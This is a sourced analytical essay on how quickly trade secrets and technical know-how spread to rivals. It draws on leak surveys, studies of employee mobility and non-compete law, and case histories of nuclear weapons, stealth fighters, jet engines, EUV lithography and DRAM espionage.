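Mansfield's 1985 result measures how long information takes to leak to rivals. His earlier study shows that rivals who have the information usually still have a lot of work to do, so a secret can give a firm more than the one-year lead that people often infer from the 1985 result.

The figure also depends on managers knowing when a rival found something out. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, who asked much the same question about timing as Mansfield had, first tested their questions in face-to-face interviews. Managers could easily say whether a leak had happened, but struggled to estimate even roughly how long it had taken. In the survey itself, only about three in ten of the firms that reported a leak gave a time. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen trusted these answers so little that they left the timing out of their main analysis.

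Managers' mistakes could make the figure too high or too low. A firm usually discovers a leak late, perhaps when a rival announces a similar project, so it may overestimate how long the leak took. It may also mistake a rival's independent idea for a leak. None of these surveys can distinguish leaks from independent ideas, and managers in the Yale survey rated independent research as the best way to learn what a competitor was doing.

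Mansfield also studied firms that made products for sale. They had to show their work to customers and suppliers, and few would have paid for security like the Manhattan Project's. His one-year estimate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly secrets leak about a weapon or software that never leaves a guarded building. However, a foreign government's spies are likely to be more determined than commercial rivals.

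### Whether copying has become faster

The Flemish figures of 2014 are almost the same as those from Mansfield's survey in the early 1980s, even though the internet has since made it much easier to copy and send documents. This is only weak evidence that secrets leak no faster than they did then. Small Belgian firms may attract less attention from rivals than the large American companies Mansfield studied, so leaks from large firms could have sped up without showing in the Flemish data.

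Technology was already moving faster inside large companies before the internet. About 27 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. These transfers were deliberate, not leaks, but they put newer technology within reach of more foreign employees and competitors.

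Industry histories offer another way to compare periods. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) counts the producers in new American industries before the shakeouts in which most of them closed. The number of carmakers grew from 3 in 1895 to over 200 by 1910, doubling about every 2.5 years on average. The number of personal computer makers grew from 2 in 1975 to over 430 by 1992, doubling about every 2.2 years on average. Imitators therefore entered the computer industry only slightly faster than they had entered the car industry eight decades earlier.

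Jovanovic and Wang explain this growth with a model in which outsiders learn by meeting producers or taking their products apart. If k firms out of a possible N already make the product, the number grows at the rate:

dk/dt = γ × k × (N − k)

Here γ measures how easily the idea spreads. An outsider's chance of picking up the idea in a given month is proportional to k, so it is ten times as high with ten producers as with one. The number of producers grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as outsiders run out. This curve fits the early history of both industries well.

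In its basic form, the model assumes that imitators pay nothing, but Mansfield's imitators paid about two thirds of the original cost. Its γ therefore includes the effect of everything that slowed entry, such as the time needed to raise money and build a factory, and cannot be used to measure how long secrets took to leak. The model does show why the first few copies matter most to an innovator. Each imitator competes with the innovator and also becomes another source for the next imitator.

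Jovanovic and Wang also asked whether a government should slow imitation to protect innovators who cannot rely on patents. They cite surveys in which only about 18 percent of American firms that do research seek any patent protection, so most innovators must earn back their investment while they are ahead. In their model, slowing the spread of ideas raises innovators' profits and encourages more of them to enter. But it also delays everyone else's production, and across the 18 industries they studied this loss outweighed the gain. They counted only the benefits of more output and lower prices, so the result does not carry over to weapons, where a government wants its rivals to produce less.

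## Employees who change jobs: evidence since the 1990s

Economists can follow job changes more easily than most leaks because job changes leave records. A patent names the inventor and usually the employer, and some governments keep registers of who works where. The surveys of the 1980s relied on what managers remembered about their rivals. Since the 1990s, researchers have instead used such records to follow thousands of engineers and other workers from firm to firm.

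### What a departing engineer may take

Under American trade secret law, employees may take their general skill and knowledge of the industry to a new job, but not their old employer's secrets. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, explained that employers find this rule hard to enforce because they must prove that the information was not generally known, that they took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the new employer misappropriated it.

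An employer has a fairly strong case against an engineer who copied documents before leaving, but it is much harder to stop engineers from using what they remember. Suppose an engineer has spent five years learning which settings ruin a batch of chips. At her next job she avoids those settings without thinking about it, and neither she nor a jury could easily say whether she is using a secret or her experience.

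Such lawsuits are slow and expensive because judges can seldom settle these questions without a trial. Suing can also spread the secret further, since a Californian employer has to identify it with reasonable particularity. Gilson suggests that delay favours the defendant.

New ideas are even harder for an employer to keep. According to Gilson, an idea belongs to the employee until "conception", the moment when the invention is complete in the inventor's mind and some objective evidence confirms it. An engineer with a promising idea can therefore wait until after leaving to write it down.

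A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time. It avoids most of these difficulties because the employer only has to show where the person now works. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) describe two people who waited for such a clause to expire. David Neeleman could not found the airline JetBlue until five years after Southwest Airlines dismissed him. Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006 and agreed not to start work there for a year.

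### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The best-known argument about job changes compares two clusters of electronics firms, Silicon Valley in California and Route 128 outside Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist, described both in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley, but by 1975 Silicon Valley had about 15 percent more. Silicon Valley had taken the lead in semiconductors and electronic components by 1970. The table gives her job figures for those two fields, as Gilson reports them.

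| Year | Silicon Valley | Route 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 10,000 | 27,500 |
| 1970 | 28,500 | 19,500 |
| 1980 | 64,000 | 19,000 |

Saxenian thought Silicon Valley outperformed Boston's Route 128 because its engineers changed jobs so often. In the 1970s, staff turnover at the Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35 percent a year. One engineer told her that people could quit on Friday and start elsewhere on Monday without selling their house or changing their children's schools. Many engineers also founded companies. Engineers who left Shockley Transistor formed Fairchild Semiconductor, and former Fairchild employees founded Intel and dozens of other firms. Along Route 128, engineers expected to spend their careers at one large firm, and few left for a start-up.

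Saxenian put this down to culture. Gilson agreed with her description but thought the law came first. Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses, while California had refused to since the 1870s, when it adopted its ban more or less by accident while reconciling Spanish, Mexican and English law. California's code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business". In 1971 its courts stopped companies from avoiding the ban by writing another state's law into their contracts.

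Gilson argues that what suits each firm does not suit firms as a group. Each firm would like to hire its competitors' engineers and keep its own, but if the law lets them all try to keep their engineers, none can hire from the others. Silicon Valley firms tried at first by suing people who left, according to a passage from Saxenian in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, but the cases were inconclusive or dragged on, and most firms came to accept turnover as part of doing business. Data General, a leading Route 128 company, went on suing competitors and former employees. This history supports Gilson's argument because it suggests that Californian employers were no more relaxed about losing staff than those on Route 128 until they found they could not stop it.

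Once hiring from rivals is normal, a firm that sues can also damage its reputation with the engineers it wants to recruit. Eleven programmers left the database company Informix for its competitor Oracle in January 1997, and Informix sued them. Oracle took out newspaper advertisements advising Informix to "Hire programmers not lawyers".

Two regions are too few to separate the effect of law from that of culture or other differences. In 2006, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer compared more regions, using a monthly government survey of households in 20 large metropolitan areas. They found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which points to state law more than to the culture of one valley. But outside the computer industry,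 Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, even though California's ban on non-competes covers every trade. The economists warned that they had no direct evidence that the ban caused the difference and could not rule out local culture.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

A cleaner test would change the law in one state and leave everything else the same. Michigan came close to this in March 1985, when its legislature mistakenly lifted a ban on non-compete clauses that dated from 1905. A general reform of competition law had repealed the statute containing the ban. More than 20 pages of official analysis of the bill never mentioned non-competes, and a Michigan employment lawyer later told Marx and colleagues that the change came "really out of the blue". Less than two years later, the legislature added the usual requirement that such clauses be reasonable in length and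 scope.

Marx and colleagues compared inventors in Michigan, which began enforcing noncompete clauses in 1985, with inventors in ten states that did not enforce them. They followed 98,468 people who had patented in one of these states before the change, and counted a job change whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. After 1985, Michigan inventors changed jobs about 20 percent less often than expected from the comparison group. Mobility levelled off in Michigan while it kept rising in the other states.

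The estimate excludes inventors at car firms, who moved more after the change, so trouble in Michigan's main industry does not explain it. Patents are a rough guide to careers because they miss jobs in which an inventor patented nothing and do not show whether a person quit or was fired. The 20 percent figure comes from a January 2008 working paper. The abstract of the published version of *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* also reports that enforcement reduced mobility, but gives no figure.

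Non-compete clauses had a larger effect on the inventors an employer would most want to keep. Mobility fell by a further 12 percent for inventors who were one standard deviation more specialised than average, and by a further 11 percent for those whose patents drew on their own firm's earlier work one standard deviation more than average. Unlike a programmer with common skills, who can find a job in an unrelated industry, a specialist in speech recognition can usually move only to a competitor.

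Some workers avoided noncompete clauses by changing industry. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical staff in Michigan became more likely to do this after 1985, and that those who did earned less, probably because their old skills were less useful. Other inventors, particularly those with the most influential work, moved to states that did not enforce the clauses. The clauses may therefore keep secrets from local rivals but spread them to other states, such as California.

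The effect in Michigan looks small beside the gap between Silicon Valley and Route 128. Gilson cites research by Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut which found that semiconductor engineers with patents changed jobs within Silicon Valley eight times as often as similar engineers did within Route 128. If enforcement cuts mobility by a fifth, a ban on non-competes would raise it by about a quarter:

1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25

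Non-compete law alone would then explain only a small part of an eightfold gap. Gilson could answer that the law shapes habits over decades, whereas Marx and colleagues studied people who had begun their careers before the law changed. Enforcement also weakened after a while. Louis Rabaut, another Michigan lawyer, rated the clauses' enforceability at 1 out of 10 before the change, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 once judges "got sick of noncompetes".

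### Whether the knowledge moves too

Almeida and Kogut used patent citations to look for evidence that people who change jobs bring knowledge to their new employers. They took important semiconductor patents and checked whether the later patents that cited them came from the same region. Inventors cited local patents more often than chance would predict, especially in Silicon Valley, and this tendency was stronger where patent holders moved more between local firms. But patents are public, so a citation does not show that a secret leaked. At most, it suggests that engineers who have worked together learn about each other's work sooner and understand it better.

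Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, used records that match Danish manufacturing workers to their employers. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later. For an average firm, the gain was 0.35 percent a year and lasted for several years. It was larger when the new hires had more education, more skill or longer service at their old firm.

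Good firms employ able people, so a firm that hires from a better one may be gaining an abler worker who brings no secrets. The effect of education and skill fits this explanation. The effect of length of service fits it less well, because someone who has spent ten years at a firm knows more about how it works than an equally able newcomer does.

The movers' pay also counts against the objection that the gain came from their general ability. In a follow-up covering 1995 to 2007, Stoyanov and Zubanov (2013) estimated a smaller total gain, 0.11 percent of output a year. The hiring firms kept at least two thirds of it, while the workers who brought the knowledge got at most 6 percent as extra pay. If general ability had produced the gain, other employers should have valued it too and bid up the movers' wages. But outside employers may not recognise ability, so the low pay is only weak evidence.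 Neither study can separate the effect of secret formulas from that of good working habits, and most of what a productive firm teaches its staff is probably not secret in the legal sense.

Employers who lose engineers also hire them. Rabaut said that Michigan employers liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" but gradually realised that the clauses also took away their "hiring sword". The exchange is uneven when one firm is well ahead, because its new hires mostly bring knowledge it already has, while the people it loses bring their new employers something new. The Danish gains came from hiring people from better firms. Mobility can thus make every firm in a district more productive while reducing the leader's lead over its neighbours.

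Firms outside an industrial district gain much less from the know-how that spreads when employees change jobs within it. Silicon Valley companies constantly lost know-how to each other, yet as a group they moved further ahead of the companies along Route 128 near Boston. Neighbouring firms can therefore leak secrets to each other quickly while increasing their lead over more distant rivals.

### When courts block a move

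Some American courts will stop an employee from joining a competitor even without a non-compete clause. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, an employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using the employer's secrets. Dogan and Slater (2023) explain that, at its most extreme, the doctrine lets a court block the job on the mere threat that this will happen, even if nobody has copied or revealed anything. Gilson warned in 1999 that it could turn trade secret law into a non-compete clause imposed by judges.

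States adopted or rejected the doctrine at different times, so economists can compare the states. Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found that engineers and scientists changed employers within a state 15 percent more often where a court had set a precedent against the doctrine. This roughly matches the Michigan result, although the two studies define a move differently.

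Blocking job moves seems to reduce innovation. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in states that strengthened employers' protection through the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors in states that did not, and found that innovation suffered. They expected this to happen because fewer people would move and so fewer ideas would mix, but found no support for that. Their results fit the explanation that inventors who cannot easily leave have less reason to impress other employers.

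However, they measured innovation by patents, and they also found signs that firms had shifted from patenting to secrecy. A firm that invents just as much but patents less would look less innovative in their data. That shift may be part of the benefit for a firm trying to stay ahead, since its rivals learn less from its patents as well as from hiring its employees.

### The law in 2026

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, finalised a nationwide ban on non-compete clauses, but a federal judge in Texas halted it before it took effect. The commission, by then under President Trump's appointees, stopped defending the ban in September 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). Two commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, argued that staff should have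 spent their time suing employers over unlawful clauses rather than working on the ban, and noted that the previous commission had brought only four such cases.

The FTC (2026) formally removed the ban from federal regulations that February. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the courts had ruled that the FTC exceeded its powers and that the rule was arbitrary.

State law therefore still decides whether an engineer can join a competitor. California's nineteenth-century ban on noncompete clauses remains in force, and most leading American AI companies are based there. Many of the newer state restrictions cover other occupations. *Why physician noncompetes are under fire* (Mathewes, 2026) reports that fourteen states have limited noncompete clauses for health workers since 2024. *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018), a post on the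 law blog Written Description, notes that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let states choose their own position on inevitable disclosure. California and many other states reject the doctrine.

Members of Congress from both parties proposed two bills on non-compete agreements in the autumn of 2026. One, described in Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026), would limit the agreements except in certain cases. *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that the other would ban them only for employees who earn less than $100,000 a year. That ban would not cover most of the engineers who know valuable secrets.

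Employers often say that without non-competes they would have to sue more people for taking secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* tested this in states that had banned the clauses. After the bans, workers changed jobs more often, but in the long run employers filed fewer trade secret claims, even though they seemed to rely more on secrecy. This is mildly reassuring for employers, though they sue only over leaks they notice and think they can prove.

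### From job changes to months

These studies show that people carry knowledge to new employers, but seldom how long that takes. Marx and colleagues could tell only that an inventor had changed employers at some point between two patent applications. Stoyanov and Zubanov found gains after one year, but their data are annual, so the new employer may have learned what it needed within weeks.

Turnover rates give a rough estimate of how long a team can stay together. If 35 percent of staff leave each year at a steady rate, a typical employee stays about 28 months. That agrees with a Silicon Valley engineer who told Saxenian that two or three years in a job was "about max". In a team of ten who all know the same secret, the first person leaves, on average, after a tenth of that time, or about three months. The table repeats the calculation for two lower rates. One is the share of Silicon Valley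 production engineers who quit for another employer in 1984, during a severe recession. The other is an eighth of 35 percent, to match the gap that Almeida and Kogut found.

| Share who leave in a year | Chance that all ten stay for a year | Average wait for the first departure |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1% | 3 months |
| 12% | 28% | 9 months |
| 4.4% | 64% | 27 months |

Leaks through departing employees should take longer than the table suggests, because a person who leaves may retire, change industry or say nothing, and may know only part of the secret. The 35 percent also covers all of the firms' staff, not just engineers who know secrets.

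If enforcing non-competes cuts departures by a fifth, as it did in Michigan, it lengthens each of these waits by a quarter. That is less than a month at the highest rate of turnover and about seven months at the lowest. Non-competes also keep employees who do leave from joining a rival, often for a year. Mansfield found that the details of a new product generally reach rivals within about a year, so a one-year clause may do little to protect information that could also leak through suppliers or the product itself. It does more to protect tacit knowledge, which spreads mainly when people move.

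## Weapons and chips that resist copying, 1990 to 2026

Some rivals have had a technological leader's plans for years and still could not build a good copy. Researchers who study such cases attribute this to a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through experience and don't write down. If they are right, a leader whose documents leak can still keep most of its lead as long as it keeps its experienced people.

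### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the people with the right skills would die without passing them on, and documents alone would not replace those skills. Their argument also appears as a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

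Researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. According to one interviewee, the laboratories' computer programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers relied on judgement for the rest of the physics, and newcomers learned that judgement by working beside experienced colleagues. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the yield measured in a test came within 25 percent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one count, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

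The factories also depended on the designers. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and only a designer could tell whether a particular scratch mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

The physicists who planned the first bomb underestimated the engineering it would require. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

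Scientists in later bomb programmes knew that a bomb would work, and some had detailed information about the design. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, they all still took longer than the Americans to build one.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to copy |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description |
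| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data on implosion |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

Britain had the best start. After the war, its more than twenty Los Alamos veterans wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the work. In 1944 planners had expected the whole British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The veterans could list the bomb's components, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

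According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the complete design of a bomb it had tested successfully in 1966, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master implosion.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq tried to solve the problem by buying specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. It also obtained computer programs useful for weapons design. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs, which a leading American designer judged "all primitive". The core it was considering was so close to setting itself off that one inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Iraq was short of skilled people. It also had to rely on uranium enrichment, a harder route, because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

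The long programmes are weaker evidence than the interviews. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Some governments were also in less of a hurry than the Americans had been in wartime. The first problem doesn't apply to Livermore, which could use American fissile material and read Los Alamos's documents. It opened in September 1952, its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until March 1955. However, it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard copying is.

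Other evidence suggests that tacit knowledge matters less than the interviews imply. Outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked. Three of the four countries that built a hydrogen bomb after the United States moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. Many of the designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, though colleagues who supported a ban described the work in the same way. All these governments wanted reliable weapons that they could develop further. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a crude bomb would need far less skill, although he later put his name to a more cautious analysis.

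MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. That fits the record better than comparing it to a barrier, since most countries that kept trying eventually succeeded.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Gilli and Gilli apply a similar argument to whole weapon systems. They think weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was in the nineteenth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

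Each added part can interfere with others, so the builders of a new aircraft spend years finding and fixing small faults. Much of what they learn is never recorded in the drawings, so a rival needs access to the organisation's experience. It also needs the laboratories, machine tools and trained workers to use what it learns, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. For example, a Soviet spy ring obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

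Even the original maker of a technology can lose the experience needed to reproduce it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. It succeeded only after spending ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli test their thesis by comparing two attempts to copy a weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and long-range guns made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its shipyards had known of the idea since 1903 but kept designing old-fashioned ships until late 1905, partly because the head of the navy did not want to pay for bigger ones. Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent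 of British shells hit their targets, as did 2.3 percent of German shells.

China began work on a stealth fighter, an aircraft that is hard to see on radar, in the late 1990s. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. The Chinese J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, but this is the catch-up lag only if the two are equivalent. Gilli and Gilli say that the J-20 is not equivalent because it is easier to detect and has worse engines and probably worse software.

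Copying does not seem to have saved China much time, since the J-20 and the American F-22 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to entering service. It may have saved some money. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, which works out to a saving of 16 to 30 percent, not the 14 to 20 percent they state.

The comparison with Germany is not quite fair, though, because Germany already had excellent steel and chemical industries in 1906, which it used for its armour and shells. China in the late 1990s had built combat aircraft only from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the difference in lags must come from how far behind each country started. Japan is a better test of the effect of complexity, because it was rich, technically advanced and had American help. Its F-2 fighter was still no better than the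 American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

The stolen data also came late in the J-20 project. The earliest of the three known break-ins came roughly a decade in, and at least one happened after the design was settled, since the plane first flew in about 2010. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that a poor early design can be improved only a little afterwards. We therefore cannot tell from the J-20 how much the same data would have helped a project that was just starting.

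China has since put perhaps 300 J-20s into service, according to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), which calls the aircraft's stealth unproven. A US Air Force research institute found that Chinese writers tend to treat stealth as a technology and overlook the tactics that make it work, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). Both judgements come from outsiders who have not tested the aircraft. The institute also reported that China has invested heavily in air defences against American stealth aircraft. If those defences work, the United States could lose much of the value of its lead before China has an equal fighter.

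### Jet engines

Engines held back China's fighters longer than any other part. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a spinning part can affect how a modern jet engine works. Engines must also be extremely reliable. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine.

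China was able to study foreign engines long before it had a stealth fighter. In the 1970s it had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans, the type of jet engine that modern fighters use. Later it assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, with Russian experts training its workers. In 2004 it broke the agreement to build its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's engines.

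Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion on an engine for its combat aircraft. The engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still had not found the main cause of its problems. At China's largest air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines. By then, China had been studying Western turbofans for about four decades.

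This supports the thesis better than the J-20 itself does, because China had the designs early and could examine finished engines. But the Chinese government gave military aviation a low priority during the Cold War, so its effort in the first two decades was far from all-out. The failures after 2010, when money was plentiful, are stronger evidence.

### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The machines make this light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focus it with mirrors that take months to produce. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came only in 2019. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales to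 China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine there.

In December 2025 Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine early that year. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. It already existed in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about how long China will need to build a machine that a factory could use.

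The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Counting from ASML's prototype, China was 24 years behind. Counting from the first commercial chips, it would be 9 to 11 years behind if it keeps to either date:

2028 − 2019 = 9 years, or 2030 − 2019 = 11 years

China would then have gone from prototype to chips in three to five years, compared with ASML's 18. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly reported a chip made on the Chinese machine, so these are still plans.

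Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019, China began a recruitment drive for chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while a camera above each desk films them, possibly to record skills that nobody has written down.

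The prototype is still weakest in its optics. The Chinese team has struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. Former ASML employees could bring what ASML knew, but probably much less of what Zeiss knew. China is also putting more researchers on other parts of the machine. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that two teams are working in parallel on the light source.

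### Memory chips

South Korea's Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing a new generation of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Mass production began in February 2016, according to Shaik (2025), in *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*. That year, prosecutors say, a Samsung researcher left for CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. Before leaving, the researcher copied about 600 manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, believing that Samsung would notice copied files or photographs.

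Prosecutors said CXMT used the notes to reconstruct the manufacturing process (*S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*). They found that its documents matched Samsung's by 98.2 percent (Diep Anh, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). Yet CXMT did not mass-produce this kind of memory until about 2023, seven years after its founding, so the catch-up lag was about seven years even though the leak lag was less than a year. CXMT took longer to put Samsung's process into production than Samsung had taken to develop it, although CXMT started without a factory or a trained workforce. It also obtained technology from another Korean firm, SK hynix, in 2020.

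South Korean courts have treated the leak as serious. In July 2025 an appeal court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager, to six years in prison (Financial News, *Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced to 6 Years in Second Trial*, 2025). In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon, a former Samsung researcher, to seven years and called the damage to Samsung and the country significant. CXMT had paid him 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) over six years (Lee, *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. The authorities also say the leak helped China progress towards high-bandwidth memory, which AI computers need (Pakistan Today, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026).

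Korean police have estimated the time saved in a separate case. Chengdu Gaozhen, another Chinese memory company, made demonstration wafers 15 months after it opened its factory, while most new plants need four to five years to develop a new chip, an investigator said in Asia Financial's *Korea nabs ex-Samsung execs in $3.2bn chip tech scandal*. On those figures the company saved:

48 − 15 = 33 months, or 60 − 15 = 45 months

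Prosecutors charged its chief executive, Choi, and its head of development, Oh, in September 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Recent Leakage of Semiconductor Technology from China All D-RAM*. The stolen documents probably account for only part of the saving, because Choi had allegedly recruited about 200 other Korean engineers, who would have saved the company time even if they had brought no documents. The 15 months cannot be compared with CXMT's seven years, because demonstration wafers come well before mass production.

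| Technology | Leader's version | Rival had plans, samples or people | Rival's version | Catch-up lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, Britain to Germany | 1906 | 1903 (the idea) | 1909–11 | 3–5 |
| Stealth fighter, United States to China | 2005 | 1999 (wreck); 2007–11 (data) | 2017, probably inferior | at least 12 |
| EUV prototype, ASML to China | 2001 | from 2019 (start of recruitment drive) | 2025 | 24 |
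| Chips made with EUV, ASML's customers to China | 2019 | from 2019 (start of recruitment drive) | 2028–30 (planned) | 9–11 |
| 10-nanometre-class DRAM, Samsung to CXMT | 2016 | 2016 | about 2023 | 7 |

### Hiring the people who know

A rival can get around the problem of tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Gilli and Gilli agree that a copier needs access to the people who worked on the original, but doubt that a few defectors would be enough. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and each knew only a fraction of it. China's chip companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since Chengdu Gaozhen allegedly recruited hundreds of Korean engineers.

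Chip companies are more exposed to this than weapons laboratories, whose staff cannot easily work for a foreign government. The Shenzhen project recruited recently retired engineers, who faced fewer professional constraints. Legal action has done little to help ASML. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer for stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents that Reuters cites.

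Hiring can shorten the delay but does not remove it. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans and still needed five years to build a bomb. Rivals can also find related skills at home, for instance among engineers at nuclear power stations, who learn to handle and machine some of the materials that go into bombs. Rivals also benefit from knowing that the leader succeeded. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the Chinese machine was "just a question of timeline" now that commercial versions exist.

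### Software

The thesis is weakest for technologies that need little industry. The political scientists Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, whom Gilli and Gilli quote as opponents, argue that rivals can exploit computer and software capabilities without huge factories, and so can copy them faster than industrial-era weapons.

Gilli and Gilli reply that software is the hardest part of a modern weapon. The F-117 was so unstable that it could not even taxi straight without its flight-control software, which took dozens of people more than twenty years to develop. But a thief can copy the software, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves note that copying a program is much easier than writing one.

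How useful a stolen program is depends on what else the thief needs to use it. The F-117's software is useless without an F-117, and Iraq's weapons software did not make up for its lack of experienced designers. But a thief can use a program that runs on ordinary computers as soon as it is installed, just as anyone with a computer could have used GCHQ's secret encryption method. The thief may still not understand the program well enough to improve it, and would then fall behind again when the leader released a better version.

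## The argument about secret AI leads, 2014 to 2024

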